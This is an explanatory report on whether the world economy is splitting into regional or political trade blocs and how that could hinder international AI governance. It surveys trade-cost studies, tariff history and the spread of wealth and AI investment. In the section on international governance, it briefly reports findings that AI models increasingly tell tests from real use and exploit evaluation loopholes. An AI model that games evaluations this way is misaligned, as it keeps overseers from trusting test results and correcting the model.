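# Regionalisation of the world economy and its risks for AI governance

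## What is regionalisation, and why might it matter for AI governance?

Regionalisation is a rise in the share of trade, investment and rule-making that takes place within groups of countries, usually neighbours. The most developed case is the European Union, whose members charge one another no tariffs and write many of their economic rules in common. An economic bloc is a group of countries that trade more freely with one another than with outsiders, by treaty or in practice. Whether the world is dividing into blocs matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the most capable AI systems come mostly from the United States and China, but people use them nearly everywhere. AI governance, meaning the laws, norms, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, may therefore depend on whether governments in different blocs can still reach agreements.

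### Regionalisation, deglobalisation and fragmentation

Writers on trade do not use "regionalisation" and "regionalism" consistently. *Emerging Asian Regionalism*, a study from the Asian Development Bank, warns in its glossary that the terminology is not standardised. It mostly uses "regionalisation" for market-led integration and "regionalism" for policies that encourage it. The wider sense of "regionalisation" covers both, since either treaties or freight costs can bring factories closer.

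Regionalisation is the movement of supply chains to nearer countries. For example, a US washing machine company that buys motors from China might switch to a factory in Mexico because the motors arrive sooner. The volume of world trade stays the same. Deglobalisation is a fall in cross-border exchange relative to world output, which happens when enough companies replace imports with domestic production, as this company would if it made the motors itself in Ohio. Geoeconomic fragmentation is a policy-driven reversal of economic integration, often along lines of political alignment. If the US government taxed Chinese motors on security grounds, the company might import the same number from Japan, an ally, instead. A tariff that moved the order from China to Mexico would count as both regionalisation and fragmentation, so it is often impossible to tell from trade figures alone which is happening.

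*It's Not Deglobalization, It's Regionalization*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that the world economy has been regionalising for five decades and that most talk of deglobalisation misses this. China's trade fell from 64 per cent of its output in 2006 to 37 per cent, which slowed the growth of world trade, while Vietnam, Mexico, Poland and others exported more. One large country can thus become less reliant on trade while trade elsewhere grows. But higher exports from Vietnam or Poland do not in themselves prove a regional pattern, because that depends on who bought the goods.

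*Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines fragmentation more exactly, counting only changes that governments chose. A fall in trade relative to output doesn't count if it happens because consumers spend more on haircuts and less on furniture. The paper also excludes financial safety rules that countries coordinate, though it concedes that the line between prudence and protectionism is often blurred. In *Cold War II?*, Gopinath (2023), then the IMF's second-in-command, lists names for the policies that do count: "friend-shoring" (buying from political allies), "de-risking" (relying less on a rival for sensitive goods) and "self-reliance".

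Aiyar and colleagues' IMF definition of fragmentation includes the loss of cooperation on global public goods, such as pandemic preparedness. This would make it true by definition that fragmentation harms cooperation on AI. The claim can be tested if fragmentation has the narrower meaning of a reversal of economic integration.

### From the post-war trade order to the tariffs of 2025

Aiyar and colleagues recount how, between the world wars, governments raised tariffs, the gold standard broke up into currency blocs, and trade became regional. After 1945, governments set up the IMF, the World Bank and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a treaty under which members cut tariffs together. From about 1980, China and other large emerging economies lowered their barriers, the former Soviet bloc joined the world economy, and in 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the trade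 rules, with a system for settling disputes between members. Trade rose faster than output until the financial crisis of 2008, then levelled off. Regional agreements multiplied alongside the global rules. The law firm White & Case (2022), using WTO data, reported 354 in force in 2022, and the WTO's *Regional Trade Agreements Database* listed 383 in June 2026, plus 67 that members had not formally notified. These "regional" agreements can link distant partners, as do recent ones between China and Congo and between India and the European Free Trade Association (Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), so a rising total does not mean that countries are trading more with their neighbours.

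The WTO's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* by Japan's trade ministry, METI. The United States blocked new appointments because it held that the body had exceeded its mandate, and by December 2019 only one member remained. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from going further by lodging an appeal that nobody can hear, known as an "appeal into the void". The WTO's head of legal affairs counted 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Members still use the rest of the system, with 55 new cases on record by October 2026, and the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, dismissed talk of its breakdown as a myth in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to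 join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The trading system took another blow in April 2025, when President Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on all imports and higher rates for 60 countries. The average US tariff rose from 2.5 per cent that January to nearly 23 per cent, according to Yale Budget Lab estimates reported by 정 in iNews24's *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* (2026). The Supreme Court struck these tariffs down in February 2026. The administration has since been rebuilding them under other laws, and its proposals of 25 November 2026 would raise the average from 11.2 to 13.9 per cent. These tariffs would make trade more expensive but do little to sort countries into camps, because they would fall on allies as well as rivals: the table in Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) shows 20 per cent for China and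 15 per cent for the European Union, Japan and South Korea.

### What international AI governance would have to do

To manage the risks of AI together, governments would need to agree on the science, test models, warn one another of incidents, set limits, and check that others keep to them. The later tasks in this list generally require more trust.

A shared scientific assessment demands the least, because it can draw largely on published research. The *International AI Safety Report* (second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The printed list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, which presumably makes it easier for governments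 that disagree about policy to take part.

Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a government has good reason to distrust a result it did not help to produce. But taking part in testing requires access to the models, so the companies with the most capable ones, known as frontier models, would have to open valuable products to foreign examiners. Whoever sends an incident warning also has to admit a failure, perhaps to a competitor. There is little incident reporting even within countries, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason why nobody can say how well current safety practices work.

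Limits need a measurable quantity. Some existing rules attach duties to the amount of compute (chips, data centres and processing time) that a developer uses to train a model. But developers can now also improve performance by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, and a limit on training alone would not cover that gain. Verification, the means by which parties check that others comply, is harder still. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on older institutions and treaties: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for sharing data, the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification and reporting, and the chemical and biological weapons conventions for transparency reviews. The nuclear comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors track physical material, whereas a trained model is a file that its holder can copy.

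### The case for coordination, and its costs

Bengio and colleagues start from the fact that developers build AI systems in one country and people use them in others. A model trained in one country may be used by hospitals in a second and by a fraudster in a third. The second and third countries can regulate use within their borders, but they have no say over how the developer trained or tested the model. If one of them imposes strict rules, firms may relocate to avoid them. If every country writes different technical standards, markets fragment and safety measures may work less well. Some governments also lack the staff to supervise AI. Because health, finance and education services around the world rely on a small number of models, a single fault can appear in many places at once.

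A government may also hold back on precautions if it thinks its rivals are not taking comparable ones, for fear of slowing its domestic industry. Coordination would help by giving each government reason to believe that its caution will not let a rival take the lead.

Officials and researchers in rival countries describe the problem in similar terms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, describes frontier risks as cross-border and calls for international coordination. This is mildly encouraging, but it does not commit anyone to act.

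Bengio and colleagues list several drawbacks of coordination, including a loss of national sovereignty, fewer chances to learn from different countries' experiments in regulation, less room to fit rules to local conditions, and long negotiations between governments that want different things. They leave open where coordination is needed and what form it should take. Delay may be the most serious drawback for AI, since the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major laws take years. By the time a treaty comes into force, its limits could be designed for models that nobody uses any more.

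However, most of these drawbacks come from common rules, and much less from shared information. A country that joins a scientific assessment or an incident-warning network can still legislate as it likes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that countries can coordinate without identical regulation everywhere, but they need to pay attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

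### The argument in four links

The worry about regionalisation and AI rests on four claims.

1. The world economy is dividing into blocs, and more of its wealth now lies outside the West (the United States, Canada, western and central Europe, Australia and New Zealand).
2. These changes raise the chance of conflict between major powers.
3. They also divide AI development, so that rival groups of countries build on separate chips, models and rules.
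4. Conflict and divided development both make agreement on AI harder.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because some could be true even if others were false. Divided AI development could obstruct an agreement even if the risk of war stayed the same, and governments could split the AI industry while ordinary trade continued as before.

Some forecasts of a more regional economy can now be checked. The World Economic Forum's *Regionalization vs globalization* (2021) quotes a January 2019 prediction in *The Economist* of deeper links within regional blocs, and a December 2020 prediction by the columnist Martin Wolf that trade would become "more regional and more virtual". The claim about blocs would weaken if trade within them had not gained share since then, or if goods still flowed between rivals through connector economies, which are countries that trade with and receive investment from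 both sides. It would also weaken if the Council on Foreign Relations is right that regional ties have been growing for fifty years, because then little has changed recently.

Estimates of how wealth is spread depend heavily on the measure used. A 2025 column in The Irish Times reports figures from Neil Shearing, an economist who expects a US-centred bloc and a China-centred one. The US-centred bloc has 68 per cent of world output at market prices but 50 per cent after adjustment for differences in price levels. It is also much wider than the West, since it includes almost all advanced economies. Shearing expects most unaligned countries to have to choose a side. If they instead keep useful ties with both powers, wealth could spread without strengthening either bloc. His firm has already moved India from "leans US" to unaligned.

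The same column treats it as obvious that a fragmenting world is likely to be dangerous, and asks whether eight decades without a war between great powers can last if those powers come to see their economic rivalry as zero-sum. This claim still needs to be checked against the historical record. It would be weaker if past blocs had fought no more often than countries outside them, or if hostility usually came before the break in trade. Aiyar and colleagues describe one case where hostility came first, in which Russia invaded Ukraine and the sanctions that disrupted trade followed.

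Continued movement of chips, capital, researchers and models between rivals would be evidence against the claim that AI development is dividing. Wide use of open-weight models across blocs would also be evidence against it, since anyone with suitable hardware can run their published parameters. The tariff proposals of November 2026 offer a small piece of evidence. According to WSOC-TV's *US to hike tariffs on China, EU, Brazil and others*, they exempt semiconductors and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea that AI data centres need. The United States is thus protecting its AI supply from its own trade policy. The exemptions do not affect what China can buy, which depends more on export controls, the legal restrictions on selling listed goods, software or knowledge abroad.

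The last claim would weaken if hostile blocs had reached and kept agreements on dangerous technologies before, or if talks tend to fail for reasons unrelated to blocs. Recent WTO history suggests the second possibility. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that in November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the organisation start filling the Appellate Body's empty seats, and the United States again refused. China, Brazil and the European Union share an interim appeal arrangement. A ban on customs duties for digital products lapsed in March 2026 because the United States and the European Union wanted to make it permanent, while developing economies worried about lost revenue. Neither dispute split members into a US camp and a Chinese one. The Mail & Guardian reported that after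 the ban lapsed, 60 of the WTO's 166 members agreed to keep one among themselves. A partial agreement can work for customs duties because the countries that sign still gain from trade with each other, but one on AI would achieve much less if a country that builds frontier models stayed outside.

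## Is the world economy splitting into blocs?

Trade between the United States and China has fallen sharply since 2017, and since 2022 trade between political rivals has grown more slowly than trade between politically aligned countries. But total world trade has kept growing, and about half of all countries have moved towards neither power. Economists disagree about whether this amounts to a split into blocs, partly because they assign countries to blocs in different ways.

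### How economists measure a bloc

The usual tool is the gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Germany should trade more with France than with New Zealand, because France is closer and has a larger economy. Economists read the gap between predicted and actual trade, called the residual, as a trade cost. If two countries trade less than predicted, the cause is presumably a barrier such as a tariff, a sanction or a lack of trust.

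Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Playing with Blocs*, an IMF working paper, apply this method to changes over time. Put simply, their equation is:

growth of exports from A to B = exporter effect + importer effect + residual

The exporter effect covers anything that changed A's sales to every customer, such as a boom in its factories. The importer effect covers anything that changed B's purchases from every supplier. The residual is whatever remains, so it must come from something specific to the pair. Bonadio and colleagues convert it into a trade cost by dividing it by minus 3, a conventional value for how strongly trade responds to costs. For example, if Poland's exports to China grew by about 30 per cent less than the two effects predict, the cost of that trade rose by about 10 per cent.

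A "trade cost" in this sense includes much more than government policy. If Chinese shoppers lost their taste for Polish furniture, or Polish firms charged more in China than elsewhere, the measured trade cost would rise even if no government had changed its policy.

To test whether trade follows politics, economists also need a measure of political distance. Most take it from votes in the United Nations General Assembly. They use each country's voting record to estimate its position on a scale, and the political distance between two countries is the gap between their positions, which are called ideal points. Some economists use these distances to sort countries into blocs before they look at trade. Bonadio and colleagues instead derive the blocs from trade data and then check them against the votes.

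### Who moved towards whom between 2015 and 2023

Bonadio and colleagues place a country in the US bloc if its trade costs with the United States fell while its costs with China rose, and in the China bloc if the reverse happened. This puts 43 of 187 countries in the US bloc and 46 in the China bloc, and leaves 98 unaligned. The US bloc is mostly European but includes India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The China bloc includes Russia, Saudi Arabia, Hong Kong and Israel. Israel's inclusion shows that the blocs are not political camps. Because the classification is based on changes in trade costs, a country that still trades heavily with the United States can be in the China bloc.

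The headline split of a quarter, a quarter and a half is weak evidence on its own. If two coin tosses had decided whether each country's costs with the United States and with China rose or fell, the split would have been about the same. The results for an earlier period are more convincing. Bonadio and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2002 to 2007 with the 66 economies for which they had detailed data, and only three, including China, landed in the China bloc. In those years, costs between the countries that now form the two blocs were falling about as fast as costs within each bloc.

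They also found that pairs of countries that voted alike at the UN in 2015 saw their trade grow faster over the next eight years, whereas voting alike in 2010 had no clear relationship with trade growth up to 2015. The link between political alignment and trade growth therefore seems to have emerged around the time of the Brexit vote and the first US tariffs on China.

Between 2015 and 2023, the cost of sending goods from the China bloc to the US bloc rose by about 11 per cent, and the cost in the other direction by 4 per cent. Costs fell by about 5 per cent within the US bloc and 7 per cent within the China bloc. Part of this contrast comes from how the blocs are defined, since a country is counted in the US bloc only if its costs with China rose. The falls within blocs offset the rises between them, so average costs barely changed.

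Bonadio and colleagues estimated the effect on incomes by changing only the trade costs in a model of the 66 economies as they stood in 2015. The median country's real income rose by about 0.6 per cent, and 51 of the 66 economies gained. Unaligned countries had the largest median gain, about 0.8 per cent. Vietnam gained 6.9 per cent because its trade costs with both the United States and China fell, while the Baltic states lost 3 to 5 per cent when their trade with Russia collapsed and nothing replaced it. Real incomes in the United States and China changed little.

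These gains are less certain than they look. The gravity equation shows only whether trade costs rose more for one pair of countries than for another, so Bonadio and colleagues set the average change in costs to make the model reproduce the actual rise in world goods trade, from 21.8 to 22.6 per cent of output. Because that share rose, the model was unlikely to find a large loss. It also omits some harms that fragmentation could cause, such as slower transfer of knowledge between countries. For 2015 to 2019 alone, the median result was a loss of 0.06 per cent, because costs between blocs had already risen but costs within them had hardly fallen. The data end in 2023, before the US tariffs of 2025. In a policy brief on the same research, Bonadio, Huo and colleagues warn that those tariffs also raise barriers within blocs, which would remove the offsetting gain from lower trade costs there.

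The model also suggests that countries aren't choosing sides for commercial reasons. The median country in the US bloc would gain about 0.2 per cent of real income by switching to the China bloc, and the median country in the China bloc would gain about 0.7 per cent by switching to the US bloc. Bonadio and colleagues conclude that the motives are probably geopolitical. If so, appealing to trade benefits may do little to bring countries back together.

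### Trade between political rivals since 2022

In *Changing Global Linkages*, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024) use UN votes to sort countries into blocs. The quarter of countries politically closest to the United States form one bloc, the quarter closest to China form the other, and the rest are nonaligned. They compare trade and investment before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in early 2022. By early 2024, trade between the two blocs had fallen about 11 per cent and the number of new foreign investment projects about 12 per cent, both relative to levels within the blocs. The result holds when they leave the United States or China out of the data. They attribute part of the decline to Russia, whose trade with the euro area collapsed while its trade with China soared.

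A relative fall of 11 per cent does not mean that trade between the blocs shrank. *Geopolitical Fragmentation of Trade* (Lachaux, 2025), a French Treasury study, examines trade between the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, and a group made up of the G7 and other countries that imposed sanctions on Russia. From 2010 to 2024, the sanctioning group's imports from the BRICS fell by about 40 per cent relative to trade involving countries outside both groups. In absolute terms those imports increased, because the BRICS' share of world trade was growing.

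Lachaux tested whether the answer depends on who is in each bloc and found that it does. He defined blocs by economic cooperation, by a 2022 UN vote about Russia and by military alliances, and the split was widest when he used military alliances. Imports by US allies from one another rose by about 40 per cent in relative terms, and their imports from Russia's allies fell by 80 per cent. But China is not in Russia's alliance, so the 80 per cent fall is much stronger evidence of the effect of sanctions than of a Chinese bloc. Gopinath and colleagues also tried a narrower pair of blocs, with the United States, Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand on one side and China, Russia and five smaller countries on the other. In their most demanding test, the estimated fall in trade was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

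Gopinath and colleagues estimate that during the Cold War, trade between the Western and Soviet-led blocs was about 67 per cent lower than trade within them, a gap around six times the present one. The Cold War gap took at least five years to become significant, so a small gap today doesn't rule out a large one later. However, governments now have more to lose from a full break, because goods trade averaged about 44 per cent of world output in 2019 to 2023, up from about 12 per cent at the start of the Cold War. Gopinath and colleagues' figure is about twice that of Bonadio and colleagues because it counts both exports and imports.

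### What happened to Chinese exports in 2025

The 2025 tariffs were a different kind of shock because the United States raised barriers against nearly everyone at once. The economist Richard Baldwin argues that they rerouted trade rather than fragmenting it along geopolitical lines. *2025 Trade* (Baldwin, 2026) divides world goods trade among six exporters and importers: the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the world. In 2024, China's exports to the United States made up 2.2 per cent of world trade and US exports to China 0.8 per cent, so the tariff war between them directly affected only about 3 per cent of the total.

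Three entries in the table account for most of the change in 2025. China's exports to the United States fell by 0.8 percentage points of world trade, more than a third of their former share. Exports from the rest of the world to the United States rose by 0.6 points, and China's exports to the rest of the world rose by 0.5. Baldwin infers that Chinese exporters found other routes and other customers. He adds that only 9 of the 108 countries tracked by the WTO imported less in 2025 than the year before, and that world trade grew as a share of output.

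The totals fit Baldwin's account, but they do not show which goods moved. A fall in imports of Chinese toys and a rise in imports of Taiwanese computer servers would produce the same pattern in the table, and server imports did rise on a large scale. McKinsey Global Institute's *Geopolitics and the geometry of global trade* (2026) reports that US imports of AI-related goods grew by about $180 billion in 2025. US companies also brought forward about $130 billion of purchases, mostly medicines and gold, to avoid expected tariffs. Both changes would raise imports from outside China without any rerouting.

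McKinsey Global Institute tried to match the goods more closely. It estimates that the United States found other suppliers for about two-thirds of the imports it lost from China. China's sales to the United States fell by about $130 billion, and it made up about $55 billion of that by selling similar goods elsewhere. These estimates support part of Baldwin's argument, but they also mean that much of China's record exports came from new business, particularly sales of parts and machinery to factories in emerging economies.

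The same study nevertheless describes 2025 as another year of realignment along geopolitical lines. Its measure of the average political distance between trading partners, weighted by how much they trade, fell by about 1.2 per cent in 2025, slightly faster than the 0.9 per cent a year from 2017 to 2024. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the United States and China are far apart politically, so a drop in trade between them lowers the world average even if no other country changes its behaviour. McKinsey Global Institute names tension between the two countries as the largest influence on its measure, and finds that the big emerging economies kept trading with all sides.

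### Are the blocs a product of the measure?

Baldwin thinks economists keep finding fragmentation because of how they measure political distance. He examines a chart from the Bank for International Settlements that uses UN votes to classify pairs of countries as allies, rivals or unclear cases. According to the chart, the United States is not an ally of Britain or Canada and is a rival of Japan, Norway and Spain. France and Italy are not allies, and China's only ally is Egypt. UN votes cover many subjects that have little to do with whom a country trusts as a supplier, which may explain some of these results.

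Baldwin then applies the chart to 2025. If the world economy were fragmenting, trade would fall between rivals and rise between allies. US–China trade did fall, but the increases were not between allies. The United States bought more from countries that the chart does not class as its allies, and China sold more to non-allies too. In Baldwin's view, economists rescued the fragmentation theory by inventing a category for these countries, "connectors".

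This is a good objection to the chart, but it weakens the other studies less. Gopinath and colleagues need only a rough ranking of countries by political closeness to the US and China, which is less sensitive to odd cases such as France and Italy. Lachaux finds a split using military alliances instead of UN votes. Bonadio and colleagues defined their blocs by trade alone and still found that trade had come to follow UN votes. All three studies cover the years before the 2025 tariffs, though, so their findings could hold for that period even if Baldwin is right about 2025.

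His argument about trade openness is weaker. He reasons that if the world were breaking into blocs, trade should have fallen relative to output. But according to Gopinath and colleagues, trade between the blocs collapsed during the Cold War while world trade grew much faster than output, because countries on the same side traded more with each other.

### Connector economies and hidden dependence

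Gopinath and colleagues tested the idea that some countries connect the two powers by checking whether those that sell more to the United States also buy more from China. Countries that gained a larger share of US imports after 2018 also received a larger share of China's exports and of its foreign investment. The link was especially strong for products on which the United States had placed tariffs, and it did not exist before the trade war. Nonaligned countries did not play this role in the Cold War, when a country's sales to the West had no relationship with its purchases from the East. In a sequel also called *Changing Global Linkages*, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2025) found that countries facing trade restrictions moved production to third countries whose exports faced few barriers.

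China's share of US goods imports fell from 22 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2023, but this overstates how much less the United States depends on China, because goods imported from other countries can contain Chinese components. McKinsey Global Institute found that China's smartphone exports fell by about $15 billion in 2025 while its exports of components rose by a similar amount, particularly to India, which sold far more finished phones to the United States. US statistics record these phones as imports from India, but they might not get made if China stopped exporting the components.

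It is uncertain how much South-East Asian countries' exports to the United States depend on Chinese inputs. McKinsey Global Institute cites analysts who put these inputs at well under half the value of the finished goods, so the countries are doing more than relabelling Chinese products. But value is an imperfect measure of dependence, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop a production line if only one country makes it.

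The difference between rerouting and fragmentation matters for the risk of war, because a conflict would remain expensive for both powers if goods still flow between them through Vietnam or India. But connector countries can play this role only while both powers tolerate it. In January 2026, Mexico imposed tariffs of up to 50 per cent on more than 1,400 products from countries with which it has no trade agreement. According to *A New World Trade Architecture with Three Regimes Takes Shape in 2026* (2026), from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, the tariffs mainly target China and other Asian countries, and were partly meant to stop Chinese firms from reaching the US market through Mexico.

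### Is trade becoming more regional?

Political blocs need not be regional. Most of these studies place Japan and Germany in the same bloc, for example, although they are on different continents. Trade has recently become less regional. In the *DHL Global Connectedness Report 2026*, written for the logistics company DHL, New York University researchers Altman and Bastian (2026) report that the share of goods trade within major world regions fell to a new low in 2025. The share was 51 per cent in the first half of that year, according to Zawya's *Global trade withstands tariff turbulence* (2025). Over the full year, traded goods travelled an average of 5,010 kilometres, the longest distance on record, according to DHL (2026). The average distance for new foreign investment projects was also a record, at 6,250 kilometres.

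Regions differ greatly in how much of their trade is internal. The Policy Center for the New South puts the share at 60 to 70 per cent for Europe, about 60 per cent for Asia as a whole and 15 to 18 per cent for Africa. Europe's figure is high partly because it has many borders, so goods driven from Rotterdam to Antwerp count as international trade, while goods driven from Los Angeles to Dallas do not. In East Asia, trade between China and ASEAN, an association of South-East Asian countries, passed $1 trillion in 2025. ASEAN's exports to the United States also rose by 29 per cent that year, so its closer ties with China did not come at the expense of those with the United States.

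McKinsey Global Institute finds that Canada's and Mexico's shares of total US trade both declined, because US trade with other countries grew faster. This happened even though US tariffs on Asia might have seemed to make a retreat to nearby suppliers more likely in North America than anywhere else. The US share of Canada's goods trade fell from 75.9 per cent in 2024 to 71.7 per cent in 2025, as Canadian firms looked for customers elsewhere. US–Mexico trade grew by 3.9 per cent to a record $873 billion, and the United States takes more than four-fifths of Mexico's exports.

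The 2019 and 2020 forecasts that trade would become more regional have therefore not come true so far, and the Council on Foreign Relations' account of five decades of regionalisation does not fit the latest data. Companies may still intend to regionalise. Supply Chain Digital's *Globalisation in Numbers* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of companies said they were carrying out regionalisation strategies. New factories take years to build, so some of these plans may not have affected the trade figures yet.

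Unusual conditions also help explain the record distances. The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that shipments of AI hardware, much of it from Asia to the United States, produced about a third of the growth in world trade in 2025, although US controls on AI chips limited China's share of these shipments. The rush to ship medicines and gold across the Atlantic before the tariffs has since reversed, according to McKinsey's *Global trade regional updates* for the first five months of 2026. Distances could shorten if the AI boom slows.

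Rule-making could become more regional even if trade does not. The Policy Center for the New South expects most countries other than the United States and China to gather around large regional trade agreements and then link those agreements. The European Union has concluded agreements with India, Indonesia and the South American group Mercosur, and has opened talks with the members of a trans-Pacific trade pact. If this continues, the world would have a US-centred system, a China-centred system and a third, larger one that follows WTO rules. Under this forecast, which is based on little more than a year of evidence, countries in the third group would keep trading with both powers, so the world would not split into two camps.

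### What does fragmentation cost?

Published estimates range from a small gain to a loss of 7 per cent of world output, mainly because the studies address different questions.

| Source | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonadio and colleagues | Gain of 0.6% in the median country's real income | Model of the changes in trade costs from 2015 to 2023 |
| World Economic Forum | Loss of $213–307 billion a year | Model of policies already in force |
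| WTO, cited by Lachaux | Loss of up to 5% of world output | Scenario of large-scale fragmentation |
| World Economic Forum | Loss of up to 6.4% of world output, or $6.9 trillion | Worst-case scenario of escalation |
| IMF | Loss of up to 7% of world output, or $7.4 trillion | Upper figure for long-term losses, published in 2023 |

All of these costs are modelled, because economists can observe tariffs, prices and shipments but not how the economy would have grown without the tariffs. Some direct costs do appear in the data. For instance, Chinese exporters of consumer goods cut their prices by an average of 8 per cent in 2025 to find new buyers, according to McKinsey Global Institute. Those cuts were a loss for the exporters but a saving for their customers, so they cannot simply be added to the global cost.

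The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) states that fragmentation is "already costing" the world $213–307 billion. Tannebaum, Borden and Oosthuizen explain the estimate in *Is global trade and financial fragmentation here to stay?* In their model, growth is 0.2 percentage points lower under the restrictions in force by March 2026 than was expected before January 2025. Much of this reduction reflects US tariffs on allies such as Japan and the European Union, so it is a cost of protectionism and only partly a cost of division into blocs.

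The larger estimates assume that governments go much further. The upper figure in the IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* is an estimate of what greater trade restrictions could do over the long term. The paper was published before the trade barriers of 2025, and world trade still grew despite those barriers. The World Economic Forum's worst case is more than twenty times its estimate for current policies. Tannebaum and colleagues call that outcome increasingly likely, arguing that industries that benefit from protection will lobby to keep it, but they give no probability.

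Countries outside the blocs have the most at stake. According to Bonadio and colleagues, they gained more than either bloc from the changes up to 2023 because they could trade with both. In the World Economic Forum's worst case, they would lose 10.7 per cent of output, well above the world average, partly because many rely on foreign capital that a divided financial system would make harder to get.

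## How much wealth and AI capacity now lies outside the West?

Adjusted for differences in price levels, roughly two-thirds of world output now comes from outside the West, up from about half in the early 1990s. China accounts for most of that change. AI capacity has spread much less. China builds its own advanced models, but the Gulf states, which can afford data centres and shares in AI companies, still depend on the United States for chips and mostly use models built elsewhere. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has also shown that drones and missiles can reach data centres in the Gulf.

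### Shares of world output

*The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026), a working paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council, uses IMF data to compare countries since 1992. It starts in that year because the IMF has no comparable earlier figures for Russia and other former Soviet countries. The first row of the table adds up the paper's figures for the 14 Western economies that each made up at least 0.5 per cent of world output in 1992. The row leaves out smaller Western economies such as Norway and New Zealand, so the true Western share is a few points higher.

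| Share of world output at purchasing power parity (%) | 1992 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Western economies | 46.1 | 37.3 | 30.5 |
| United States alone | 19.7 | 17.1 | 14.6 |
| China | 4.0 | 12.7 | 19.6 |
| India | 3.2 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

China's share rose by about as much as the combined share of the 14 Western economies fell. India gained 5 points, and Japan, which is outside the West as defined here, lost about as many. Saudi Arabia, the largest Gulf economy, has a slightly smaller share than in 1992. The Gulf states matter because their governments control large sums and have chosen to spend them on AI, even though their economies have not grown faster than the world's.

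Purchasing power parity (PPP) is an exchange rate at which a sum of money buys the same amount of goods and services in two countries. Suppose a dental check-up costs $100 in Chicago and the equivalent of $20 in Chennai. At market exchange rates, the Indian check-up adds a fifth as much to world output as the American one, but at PPP they add the same amount. Such services tend to cost less in poorer countries, so these countries' economies look larger at PPP. ICAEW, an English accountancy body, puts India at 3.6 per cent of the world economy at market rates and 8.5 per cent at PPP. Australia's prices are high, so its share falls from 1.5 per cent at market rates to about 1 per cent at PPP.

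At market exchange rates, the United States is still well ahead. *List of countries by largest historical GDP*, an online table compiled from IMF, World Bank and UN figures, gives 2025 output as $30.8 trillion for the United States, $19.6 trillion for China and $3.9 trillion for India. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China's output was $41.2 trillion and India's $17.3 trillion. Between 2020 and 2025, China's output fell from 71 to 64 per cent of US output at market rates, but rose from about 122 to 134 per cent at PPP. A likely reason is that US prices rose faster than Chinese prices and the yuan did not strengthen enough to compensate.

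For AI, the better measure depends on what a country wants to buy. An advanced American chip or a share in OpenAI costs about the same in dollars wherever the buyer lives, so market exchange rates are the better guide to who can afford them. PPP is more useful for things a country buys at home, such as construction work and engineers' time.

### What money can buy in AI

Wealth can buy data centres, chips, a stake in AI companies, or the ability to build frontier models. A country can have one of these without the others.

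Sanyal and colleagues estimate that China accounted for 32 per cent of world savings in 2025, against less than 10 per cent for the United States. They multiply each country's savings rate by its output at purchasing power parity, a method they call a simple approximation. It probably exaggerates how much China could buy abroad with its savings.

Private investment in AI is much higher in the United States than in China. In *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, Yurieva reports that it reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures probably understate China's total spending because they leave out government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state steers money into industries it favours. The gap in total spending is therefore probably smaller than 23 to 1, but we can't tell by how much from private investment alone.

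The American total can also mislead because it counts investment by where the money went, and some of it came from abroad. European private equity and venture capital firms invested $6.8 billion in European Union AI companies in 2025 and $6.2 billion in American ones. When a Gulf government fund buys shares in a Californian company, the purchase presumably counts as US private investment too, although the fund and its money belong to a foreign state.

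Sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds often built from oil or trade surpluses, hold much of the Gulf's money. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that state-backed investors from the region are significant shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest AI funds ever. Joseph Farsakh's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had committed about $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology by early 2026. That is nearly nine times all private AI investment in the United States in 2025, so it's best to treat the figure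 as long-term promises rather than spending.

A minority shareholder earns part of the profits if the company does well, but its stake doesn't entitle it to a copy of the company's models or a say in how the company tests them.

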